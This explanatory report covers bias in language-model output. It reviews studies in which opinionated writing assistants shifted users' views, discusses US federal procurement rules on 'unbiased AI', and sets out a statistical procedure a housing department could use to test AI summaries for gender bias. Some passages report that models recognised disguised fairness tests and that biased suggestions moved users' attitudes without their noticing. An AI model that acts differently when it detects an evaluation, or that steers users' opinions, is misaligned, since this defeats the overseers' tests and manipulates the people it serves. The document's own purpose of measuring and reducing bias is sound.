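Biased suggestions can also change what people believe. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others were helped by a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue their text, which the researchers had set to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

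People who wrote with an opinionated AI assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its position as people who wrote alone, according to 500 independent judges who read the posts. The views they stated in a survey after the task had also moved towards that position, which suggests that they had done more than accept convenient sentences.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, which reports two experiments with 2,582 participants. Participants' views again moved towards the position the assistant's suggestions favoured, and most didn't notice the bias. The new information in the suggestions did not fully explain the shift. Warning people about the bias before they wrote, or telling them about it afterwards, did not reduce the effect.

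The effect on editors may be smaller, because these participants were writing with the assistant, whereas an editor usually reads a finished draft. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a notice such as "this draft may be biased" will help much. An editor who spends an afternoon polishing a model's argument for a rent cap may also be a poor judge of its balance.

### Comparing review designs

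There is some evidence for several ways of organising a review, but little of it comes from editors checking a model's drafts for bias.

| Design | What it could catch | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Forming a view before seeing the draft | Omissions and unusual emphasis | Tested on other tasks |
| Reading the source material | Unsupported wording, missing facts, weak sources | Used in the EBU study, but not compared with other designs |
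| Comparing swapped versions | Differences between groups | Tested as a way to measure bias, but not as routine review |
| Blind review | Judgements that depend on who wrote the text or whom it describes | Used in several studies, but its benefit is unmeasured |
| Reviewers with different politics | Loaded words and missing arguments | Indirect |

**Forming a view first.** A housing officer could read Hale's file and write down the two or three facts that matter most before opening a summary of it. If the officer writes "rent now under control" and the summary leads with missed appointments, the officer can easily see the difference in emphasis. The hiring experiment gives this approach some support, because people without AI advice showed little bias. But people who make up their minds first may still change them once they see the advice.

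*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to reduce people's reliance on wrong AI suggestions. In the experiment, 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. One method asked them to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. Overall, methods that made people think for themselves reduced this reliance more than explanations from the AI did, though people liked these methods less. However, a meal's carbohydrate content can be measured, while an editor judging tone has no such answer to check against. Deciding first also can't correct a bias the editor already holds.

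Comparing a summary with its source can show what the summary left out, such as the health problems that Gemma omitted for some women. The EBU study shows that trained journalists can find such faults with clear criteria and enough time. How many they missed is unknown, because nobody had planted known errors in the answers. An organisation could measure how often a reviewer misses errors by adding a few altered summaries to the reviewer's normal pile and counting how many the reviewer catches.

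**Comparing swapped versions**

A reviewer who reads the male and female versions of a summary side by side can spot where one has "unable to wash" and the other has "has some help with washing". For the care records, software did most of this comparison across thousands of pairs. People can do it on a smaller scale, as research assistants did when they compared answers about China from Chinese and English prompts. A single pair can differ by chance, so the reviewer needs to record which version is harsher each time and add up the results.

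In a blind review, what to hide from the reviewer depends on the task. The EBU study hid the assistant's name so that a journalist's opinion of Gemini, for example, would not affect the rating. In a swap test, someone can replace "Mr Hale" and "Mrs Hale" with "the tenant" in both summaries and shuffle them, so that the reviewer judges the wording without knowing which version is which.

Hiding gender is less useful when a reviewer sees only one draft. If the model has described a woman's needs too mildly, removing "Mrs" doesn't correct the description. It also keeps the reviewer from asking whether the model would have described a man the same way.

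**Reviewers with different politics.** A conservative reader is more likely than a liberal one to object to "so-called family values", and a tenants' campaigner may notice a missing argument that a landlord would not. The closest evidence comes from Wikipedia, where *The wisdom of polarized crowds* (Shi et al., 2019) found that articles edited by politically balanced groups tended to be of higher quality than those edited by more uniform groups. The study was observational, and the editors were writing articles together rather than checking a model's draft.

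If an organisation uses this design, the reviewers should mark up the text separately before they discuss it, so that the more confident one doesn't decide the outcome. They should also have the sources in front of them, because otherwise they may agree on a midpoint between their views when the evidence supports one side.

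## The US federal rule on buying unbiased language models

Reviewers check a model's text after an organisation starts using it, but a buyer can also set a standard beforehand in the purchase contract. US federal agencies have had to do this since December 2025, so their experience shows what happens when a definition of bias becomes a contract term.

The rule began with an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. Under it, agencies may buy only models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles":

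- **Truth-seeking:** a model must answer requests for facts or analysis truthfully. It must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality:** a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into its output, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

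Truth-seeking concerns how well the output matches the facts, while neutrality is closer to balance between contested views. Neither principle requires the equal treatment that a swap test measures.

The order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of a dogma. Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, left that example out of his instructions to agencies for carrying out the order. He issued them on 11 December 2025 as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which expires after two years unless the office extends it.

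### What vendors have to supply

The memorandum covers the language models that agencies buy, including models inside other software. It exempts national security systems and models under free open-source licences, although agencies should still check the latter before using them. For everything else, an agency must request four things from the vendor:

1. An acceptable use policy.
2. A model, system or data card, which usually summarises the training, the known risks and some test scores.
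3. Resources for users, such as tutorials.
4. A way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. A general inbox is enough.

None of these has to include the result of a political bias test. An agency that wants more evidence, for instance because the public will use the model, may ask for further information:

| Subject | What the agency may request |
|---|---|
| Training and operation | Steps that affect accuracy, system prompts, types of output the model blocks, deliberate attempts to provoke biased output, work done abroad, changes made to satisfy foreign rules |
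| Test results | Methods and results of bias tests, such as paired political prompts, and scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions, in several languages where necessary |
| Controls | Custom instructions, tools for comparing models, features that make a model cite its sources |
| Changes by other companies | Instructions, filters or further training that a reseller added |

A vendor could offer evidence like OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of political balance. The mention of languages is sensible, since an English-only test would miss the gap between Chinese and English answers about China. But Vought sets no pass mark, so an agency has no basis for deciding whether a vendor's score is good enough.

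Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, which must include a way for staff to report violations. Staff reports should catch blatant cases, such as a model that gives an unprompted opinion on a candidate. They are less likely to catch differences in how a model treats groups, because these seldom show in a single summary.

Agencies are supposed to make the relevant requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, meaning important enough that a breach can end the contract. A vendor that breaks the rules gets a chance to correct the violation. If it refuses, the agency can terminate the contract for default, and under the order the vendor then pays the cost of taking the model out of service.

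### Bias that nobody intended

The neutrality principle bars developers from *intentionally* encoding partisan judgements. This clearly covers a hidden instruction to praise one party, but it may not cover bias that a model picks up from its training text without anyone intending it. For example, a model might write "claimed" more often for unions than for the government because its training text did, or absorb the phrasing of Chinese state media from ordinary web pages.

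The order doesn't settle whether a bias counts as intentional if a developer finds such a slant in its own tests and releases the model anyway. Knowing about a bias isn't the same as intending it, but an agency might argue that the developer chose to leave it in place.

An agency could rely instead on the principle's first sentence, which requires models to be neutral tools and doesn't mention intent. But that sentence also uses the word "manipulate", which suggests a deliberate act. Another passage of the order describes the second principle as a requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments", and a developer can't disclose a judgement it doesn't know its model makes. So the narrower reading seems more natural, though the wording leaves room for the broader one.

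The truth-seeking requirement covers some of the remaining bias, whether or not anyone intended it. After training on scripted Chinese news, Llama answered that China is a democracy. An agency could treat that answer as inaccurate or not objective without asking why the model gave it.

The two summaries of Hale's file are harder to judge. Both are accurate, so a violation would have to rest on the word "objectivity", which neither the order nor the memorandum defines. The truth-seeking principle also applies only to requests for facts or analysis, so it probably doesn't cover a model that writes a strong persuasive essay for one user and a weak one for another user on the opposing side.

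Read strictly, the federal principles cover deliberate slant and false or overconfident statements. They largely don't cover unintended differences in tone, emphasis and effort, which make up much of the implicit bias that researchers have measured.

### How the Department of Energy applied the rule

A clause in the Department of Energy's letter to its contracting officers (2026), issued on 8 May, goes further. It defines neutrality as not "systematically" favouring or disfavouring any party, ideology or viewpoint in the system's default behaviour. The definition does not depend on intent, so a slant inherited from training data could breach the contract.

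The department kept the intent requirement in part of the clause. A later paragraph bars partisan framing only if it is intentional, but bars default answers that promote or disadvantage a viewpoint, again regardless of intent. If a contractor's model stresses one side's concerns by accident, the contractor could cite the rule on framing, and the department could cite the rule on default answers.

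The clause also requires some of the evidence that the memorandum made optional. Contractors must test for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, using paired prompts where feasible, and must recheck compliance every year. The demographic tests could cover differences between men and women like those in the care summaries. It is less clear who writes the tests, because the clause describes them as "Contractor provided", "government approved" and "Government-defined".

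If the department finds a material failure, the contractor has a set period to fix it at its own expense. After that, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or end the contract.

This version of the clause requires both truth and equal treatment of viewpoints but does not specify which takes priority. Where the evidence favours one side, a cautious contractor might present both sides as equally well supported.

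The clause is also narrower than the memorandum. It applies only where AI is a predominant part of the purchase, and for now it excludes the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's laboratories.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many other agencies buy through, so its contract wording affects them too. It published drafts of a clause in March and June 2026 and issued the final version at the end of September. The March draft was *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026). *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), written by lawyers at Jenner & Block, compares the two drafts, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026)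 describes the final version.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure the model follows both principles | Ensure it follows them | Make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
| Ideology | Names DEI as a dogma | Refers to "ideological dogma" in general | Drops most of the neutrality wording |
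| Government tests | Secret benchmarks at any time | Secret unless the government penalises a vendor for bias | Automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", among other things |
| Removal costs after termination | Reasonable costs | Capped at a percentage set in advance | Capped at 25% of the order |

The June draft came closest to addressing how bias gets into a model. It listed training data selection, later training, system prompts and retrieved documents as ways of introducing ideological content. The list left the question of intent open, because a developer can choose a dataset deliberately without intending every slant in it.

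The final clause lets the government test for bias without proving intent and suspend a model at any time. Contractors must report any change that materially increases bias in the output within seven days. But their duty now concerns factual answers, so the government might suspend a model over a measured difference in tone even though the contractor is not in breach.

The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording may change again. The executive order still binds agencies. Contractors may have to document how they test for compliance with "unbiased AI principles", although the clause no longer lists them.

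### Who decides what is neutral?

Supporters can point to real failures. The order describes one AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the US Founding Fathers in images, and another that refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements but produced them for other races. These look like the overcorrection researchers have also seen in hiring tests. However, both examples involve images, and the memorandum applies to image generators only "where practicable".

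The order also presents the rule as limited. The government chooses what it buys and leaves private customers free to buy something else. Vendors can meet much of the neutrality requirement by disclosing their system prompts and test results, which would help any buyer. Even some critics accept the aim. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that "we very much do want to evaluate them for bias".

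McSherry objects to the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" because it could mean different things to different people. An official could label a disfavoured view ideological and refuse to work with a vendor whose model expresses it. The order gives some grounds for this worry, because the only dogma it names, DEI, is one the administration opposes. It lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as part of DEI in AI, so a model that explains research on either might look suspect.

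The law firm Baker Botts warned that under the March draft, officials might treat a company's tests for demographic bias as prohibited ideology. The order also lists discrimination by race or sex as part of what it opposes. A vendor could reasonably argue that a swap test detects such discrimination, but it would have to convince the agency that decides whether to keep paying it.

Secret benchmarks add to the pressure. Secrecy is reasonable because vendors can train a model to pass tests they have seen. But a vendor that doesn't know the standard has an incentive to guess what officials want, and the safest guess is whatever the current administration believes. Under the June draft's compromise, the government would have revealed a benchmark once it relied on it to penalise a vendor, so the vendor could at least have disputed the result.

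This argument is about incentives, and nobody has yet shown that the rule changed a model's answers. Researchers could test this by giving the same political prompts to a vendor's government and commercial versions. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another critic, thinks the final clause gives officials less room to coerce vendors than the drafts did, but still some. McSherry said in October that people would have to see how it works in practice.

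Companies mostly raised a more practical objection, that many vendors resell models they didn't build and can't retrain. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) quotes a contractors' coalition whose members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". The objection seems fair about training, but a reseller can still test the product it sells and disclose the instructions it added.

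New York City's law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144, avoids some of these disputes by specifying a statistic. Employers that use such a tool must have an independent auditor calculate its impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often, and must publish a summary of the results. If a tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. Anyone with the same data gets the same ratio, and nobody has to prove what the developer intended. Auditors can calculate it because hiring tools produce scores or selections that can be counted, whereas the tone of a summary written by a language model has to be rated first. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool.

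## A testing and review procedure for an organisation

A public body that uses a model to write summaries must choose its own measures of bias, because it has no set formula like the ratio that New York's hiring law requires auditors to calculate. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, recommends ready-made tests for some risks but none for biased decisions, because each use needs its own definition of fairness.

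Suppose a council's housing department uses one AI product to summarise tenants' files, write briefings with citations for councillors, and draft a newsletter. It could test the product in nine steps:

1. List the uses and rank them by the harm that biased output could do.
2. State the standard that each use has to meet.
3. Choose a test that fits the standard.
4. Write down how staff will score the output, and what result will trigger action.
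5. Draw a random sample of real documents.
6. Run the product with the settings that staff actually use.
7. Apply a fix if the result is over the limit.
8. Test again on new documents.
9. Repeat the test after every change of model or prompt, and at fixed intervals.

### Uses, standards and tests

| Use | Possible harm | Standard | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of tenants' files | A tenant waits longer for help or faces closer monitoring | Equal treatment, and agreement with the file | Swap test, and comparison with the file |
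| Briefings for councillors | Councillors see only one side's evidence | Balance on questions of value, and agreement with sources on questions of fact | Paired prompts, a citation log and opening the links |
| Newsletter | Careless wording that an editor can correct | House style | Normal editing |

The summaries come first because they affect individual tenants. They need two standards because a swap test misses omissions that affect both versions. The department excludes files in which gender matters to the decision, such as those involving domestic violence, and staff read those in full.

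For the briefings, the *Generative AI Profile* (2024) from the US standards agency NIST adds the useful step of checking citations before launch and during normal use.

### Choosing the scoring method before the test

The department wants to know whether the product describes men more harshly than women. Staff could rate each summary from 1 to 5, count unfavourable sentences, or put the two versions side by side and pick the harsher one. If they try all three methods before choosing one, they may pick the one that gives the answer they hoped for.

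The design of a test can greatly affect how much bias it finds. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models 600 invented requests for help with rent, medical bills or education. The models slightly favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some groups when they ranked requests side by side. When the models divided $10,000 among several applicants, the racial gap was $36 if the requests differed only in the name, and $121 if they also differed in other ways that disguised the test.

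Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and emergency care. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The reversal did not recur, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They let models give applicants tied ranks, whereas Lukk's task forced a strict order, which may explain part of the difference.

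The design of the test still affected what they found:

- **Format:** the models rated Black job applicants 0.047 points higher than white ones on a five-point scale, which would have counted as significant on its own. The rankings showed no detectable difference.
- **Order:** the applicant at the top of the list gained 0.094 standard deviations in the rankings. The largest effect of race or gender was 0.049.
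- **Wording:** the researchers asked the models what the disguised ranking requests were for. Offered "a test of fairness" as one of five options, the models chose it for 70% of the requests. When they answered in their own words, they described only 2% that way.

The paper's title overstates the evidence, because the gap between the order effect and the largest demographic effect could be due to chance. But Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their main test before collecting any data. A tester who hadn't done so could have tried every format, reported only the ratings, and announced a bias in favour of Black applicants.

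The department therefore writes and dates a one-page plan with two measures. The first is the share of sentences in a summary that describe the tenant unfavourably. The second is the share of explanations in the tenant's file, such as a doctor's letter about missed appointments, that the summary leaves out. The plan includes examples of each, and the people scoring the summaries don't see the tenant's gender.

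The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI bodies, recommends in its *Best Practice* (2026) guidance that testers use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model. If testers revise the method, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. The guidance is mainly for tests of what models can do and excludes tests of how they tend to behave, but this advice applies equally well to tests for bias.

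Staff should also check that the scoring can detect a bias they have planted. They could add an unfavourable sentence to some of the male versions and see whether the gap appears. When Vohra and Ravikiran planted gaps of 0.50 and 0.25 in their rankings, they measured 0.48 and 0.19. They couldn't distinguish planted gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero, so their rankings could easily have missed a real bias that small.

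### Sampling files and running the product

The department draws 170 files at random from the past year, 85 about women and 85 about men, and makes a second version of each with only the gender changed. The equal split cancels out most of the effect the rewriting might have. Real files are better than invented ones because they contain the abbreviations, gaps and repeated entries that the product handles every day. The department sets aside another 170 files for the retest and keeps all the files in its secure system.

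Every file has to appear in both versions. Vohra and Ravikiran failed to do this in a side test of different instructions, which at first showed a gap of 0.32 against Black applicants because their schedule had put Black names on weaker applications more often. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01.

Staff then run the files through the product as they normally use it, with the same model, system prompt, templates, search and memory settings. Testing the underlying model through a developer interface could give a different result. For example, when Vohra and Ravikiran switched on reasoning for two models, in a test they call exploratory, the rating advantage for Black job applicants fell from 0.075 to 0.009.

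Each version of a file goes into a separate conversation. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under different names, the models ranked all four equally every time. The models described 89% of these requests as tests of fairness or bias, but never described a single-application request that way. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't prove a hidden preference. But a prompt containing both versions of Hale's file would reveal little about how the product summarises one file in ordinary use.

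Staff run each version twice to measure the noise floor and average the two scores.

### The limit and the number of files

The department decides to accept a gap of up to 0.05 between men and women. For ten-sentence summaries, that limit is one extra unfavourable sentence in every two summaries. The limit is a judgement about harm, so the managers responsible for housing decisions should set it, not the people running the test.

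IMDA suggests several reference points for such limits, including earlier versions of the product and the people who used to do the work. The department could ask different caseworkers to summarise the two versions of 20 files, though such a small sample would give only a rough idea of the caseworkers' bias.

Some faults need a stricter rule than an average. IMDA describes a testing service for Singapore's government chatbots. Its default pass mark is 95% safe responses, but a single failure in a high-stakes category requires investigation. The housing department might likewise investigate any summary that invents an offence.

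The number of files depends on the gap the department wants to detect and on how much the gap varies from file to file:

pairs needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of the differences)² / (gap to detect)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that a fair model would produce a false alarm in 5% of tests. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the chosen size. A pilot with 30 files suggests that the differences have a standard deviation of 0.20, so the department needs:

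2.8² × 0.20² / 0.05² ≈ 126 pairs

Halving the gap to 0.025 would quadruple the number to about 500.

Pairing saves a lot of work. Without it, the department would have to compare summaries of different men and women, and would need about 565 files from each group if scores within each group had a standard deviation of 0.30. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study of 11 models in which the usual impact ratio was too imprecise to support strong conclusions. But when the researchers changed only names and pronouns in the same applications, they found small but consistent differences, often of a few percentage points.

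However, 126 pairs may not be enough to show that a model is fair, because a test that finds no significant gap could have been too small to detect one. The department therefore requires the whole 95% confidence interval, the range of gaps compatible with the data, to lie between −0.05 and 0.05. A model with no bias would meet this condition about 60% of the time with 126 pairs and about 80% of the time with 170, so the department chose 170.

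Ten summaries of each of 17 files would not count as 170 independent pairs, because summaries of the same file tend to be similar. A statistician can allow for this with a model that includes the effect of each file. NIST reports that such models often measure the uncertainty of test results more precisely than current methods.

### Testing five gaps at once

The department also changes tenants' names to suggest a different ethnicity, and changes their ages where age is irrelevant to the decision. This gives it five tests. Even if the product had no bias, five independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time.

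The Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps that a tester reports as significant. It uses the p-value of each test, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each one with a limit:

limit = 0.05 × position in the list / number of tests

The tester then finds the last p-value in the list that is within its limit. That result and all those before it count as significant.

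| Test | Average gap | p-value | Limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, unfavourable sentences | 0.060 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | Fix |
| Ethnicity, unfavourable sentences | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.02 | Fix |
| Gender, explanations left out | 0.034 | 0.027 | 0.03 | Fix |
| Age, unfavourable sentences | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.04 | Test more files |
| Ethnicity, explanations left out | 0.016 | 0.30 | 0.05 | Pass |

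The last p-value within its limit is 0.027, so the top three results are significant. The result for ethnicity and unfavourable sentences is significant even though its p-value of 0.023 is above its limit of 0.02, because a later result is within its limit. Without the correction, the age result would have been significant too. The method works for independent tests and for tests whose results tend to rise and fall together, as these may.

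The decisions follow a rule that the department wrote into its plan:

- **Pass:** the whole confidence interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05.
- **Fix:** the gap is significant after the correction, and the interval extends beyond 0.05 in either direction.
- **Test more files:** neither of these applies.

With 170 pairs, each interval extends about 0.03 either side of the average. The gap of 0.060, with men getting the harsher summaries, could be from 0.03 to 0.09. The age gap could be from 0.001 to 0.061, so the department cannot confirm an age bias or rule out one large enough to matter.

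### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Scoring 340 summaries at three minutes each takes one person 17 hours, or 34 hours for both runs. A model grader is faster but makes mistakes, so the International Network recommends checking its scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

The department has the product write 500 test briefings, and a grader flags 12% of them for adding a judgement that isn't in their sources. Staff also check a separate set of briefings by hand and find that the grader catches 80% of the biased ones and clears 95% of the unbiased ones.

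Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical testing to correct for such errors:

estimated true rate = (share flagged + share of unbiased texts cleared − 1) / (share of biased texts caught + share of unbiased texts cleared − 1)

For the department, this gives:

(0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75 ≈ 9%

If about 93 of every 1,000 briefings are biased, the grader catches 75 of them and wrongly flags 45 of the other 907. It therefore flags 120 briefings, or 12%, and more than a third of those flags are false alarms. If the grader had flagged only 5% of the briefings, the estimated share of biased briefings would have been zero, because false alarms alone could explain all the flags.

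If staff checked 50 biased briefings and 100 unbiased ones, the 9% estimate would have a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 16%, using the method that Lee and colleagues recommend. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unbiased briefings, because a small change in the false alarm rate changes the estimate a lot when real bias is fairly rare. Checking 400 unbiased briefings instead of 100 would narrow the interval to about 5% to 15%.

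Staff shouldn't choose the biased briefings for testing the grader from those it has already flagged, because it would then appear to catch every biased text. A random sample avoids this problem, but if only 9% of briefings are biased, staff would have to read about 550 to find 50 biased ones. They could instead add bias to some clean briefings, though planted bias may be easier for the grader to detect than bias that occurs naturally.

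The grader's error rates can also change with the model that wrote the text. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a grader's quality by adding its two accuracy rates and subtracting 1. The department's grader scores 0.75 on this scale, and one that guessed would score 0. A grader that marked two models' answers to biology questions scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Fiedler shows that reusing error rates measured on one model's text for another's can make the worse model look better.

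The same could happen after an update to the department's product. Suppose the grader flags 10% of the new model's briefings. With the old error rates, the corrected figure is 0.05 / 0.75, or about 7%, which looks like an improvement on 9%. But if the new model's bias is subtler and the grader catches only 50% of it, the corrected figure is 0.05 / 0.45, or about 11%. Staff therefore need to check a new sample by hand after each change of model. They should also check whether the grader makes more mistakes on texts about one group than about another.

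### Fixing and retesting

IMDA recommends trying changes to the system prompt or input filters before retraining or replacing a model, because these changes are easier to make. An input filter could remove a tenant's gender before the model reads the file, though this alone may not be enough.

In the example, the department replaces the system prompt's instruction to "be brief and flag risks" with a fixed list of headings: payments, appointments, current arrangements, and any explanation in the file. It then runs the new prompt on the 170 files it had set aside. The gap in unfavourable sentences is now 0.01, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.04, which passes that test. The department repeats the other four tests too, because fixing one gap can widen another. Staff also compare a sample of the new summaries with the files, in case the new prompt has made the summaries equally poor for everyone.

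Testing on new files keeps the department from mistaking a lucky result for a fix. If the department tried five prompts that all left a true gap of 0.06, the smallest measured gap would average about 0.04 by chance alone, assuming independent errors. If no prompt passes on new files, the department should stop using the product for summaries or require staff to read the whole file before making a decision.

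A pass applies only to the version the department tested. For *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026), Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost had 12 models invent 120,000 people in total and measured how strongly traits such as gender were linked to occupation and social class. Newer models weren't consistently fairer, and some biases that had shrunk in one release returned in a later one.

IMDA's advice on when to retest gives the department a simple schedule:

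| Event | What to run |
|---|---|
| New model, system prompt, search system or major feature | All the original tests |
| A complaint or report from staff | The original tests, with new cases that cover the problem |
| Scheduled review | A small part of the original tests |

A supplier may update a model without telling its customers, so a short monthly check is worthwhile. Using 20 pairs gives the department an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.125, so the check can reveal a sudden change but not a small drift. NIST also suggests having people regularly review a sample of real output, which could reveal problems that nobody thought to test for.

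### Who owns the work and what to record

One named manager should be in charge of the procedure and have the authority to stop the department from using the product. In the housing department, this should be the head of the service, because that person is responsible for decisions about tenants. An IT manager can run the product but shouldn't decide how much bias tenants have to accept.

NIST recommends that people who didn't build the system help test it, and that testers share their results with whoever approves its release. If the department can't afford an outside auditor, a colleague from another team could help with the testing. NIST also advises consulting experts in the field and the communities affected. Caseworkers and tenants' representatives could help decide which sentences count as unfavourable, since a phrase like "known to the service" may sound neutral to a manager but not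 to a tenant.

The department keeps a record of each test that contains:

- The dated plan, with its measures, limits and scoring instructions.
- The product, model version, system prompt and settings.
- How staff chose the files, and which files they excluded.
- All the outputs and scores, including unclear results and failed fixes.
- The grader's instructions and measured error rates.
- Any change to the method, with the reason and its effect.
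- Risks that staff couldn't measure, and why.
- The decision, and the name of the person who made it.

NIST also recommends the second-to-last entry, which here would include any bias already in the caseworkers' notes. IMDA describes its guidance as aligned with ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems. A council that follows this standard can probably keep the test records with the rest of its evidence instead of setting up a separate system.

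Official advice is still changing, so the department should note which version of any guidance it followed. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft for organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it. In August 2026, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* introduced another draft, which includes a four-stage method for designing a custom assessment.

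### What a small organisation can do in a day

A charity with five staff can't test 170 files, but it can look for a large bias in its riskiest use of AI. In the morning, someone picks 20 typical files, swaps the gender in a copy of each, and has the product summarise all 40 in separate conversations with memory off. They then hide the gender in the summaries and shuffle the order within each pair.

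In the afternoon, two colleagues separately mark the harsher summary in each pair, then settle any disagreements before they find out which version is which. If one gender's summaries are harsher in at least 15 of the 20 pairs, the charity should act, because a fair model would produce a result this lopsided only about 4% of the time. If the colleagues see no difference in five pairs, they leave those out, and the charity should act if one gender's summaries are harsher in at least 12 of the remaining 15.

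A lower count doesn't show that the product is unbiased. If the model wrote the harsher version for men in 75% of pairs, this test would detect the bias only about 62% of the time. The charity can repeat the test with new files each month and add up the results, as long as the model and prompt stay the same and the charity decides in advance how many months to include.

With the time left, staff can open every link in five recent briefings and ask the supplier for its own test results. They should record the date, model, settings and count on one page. If the count reaches 15, staff should read the full file before each decision until a fix passes the same test.
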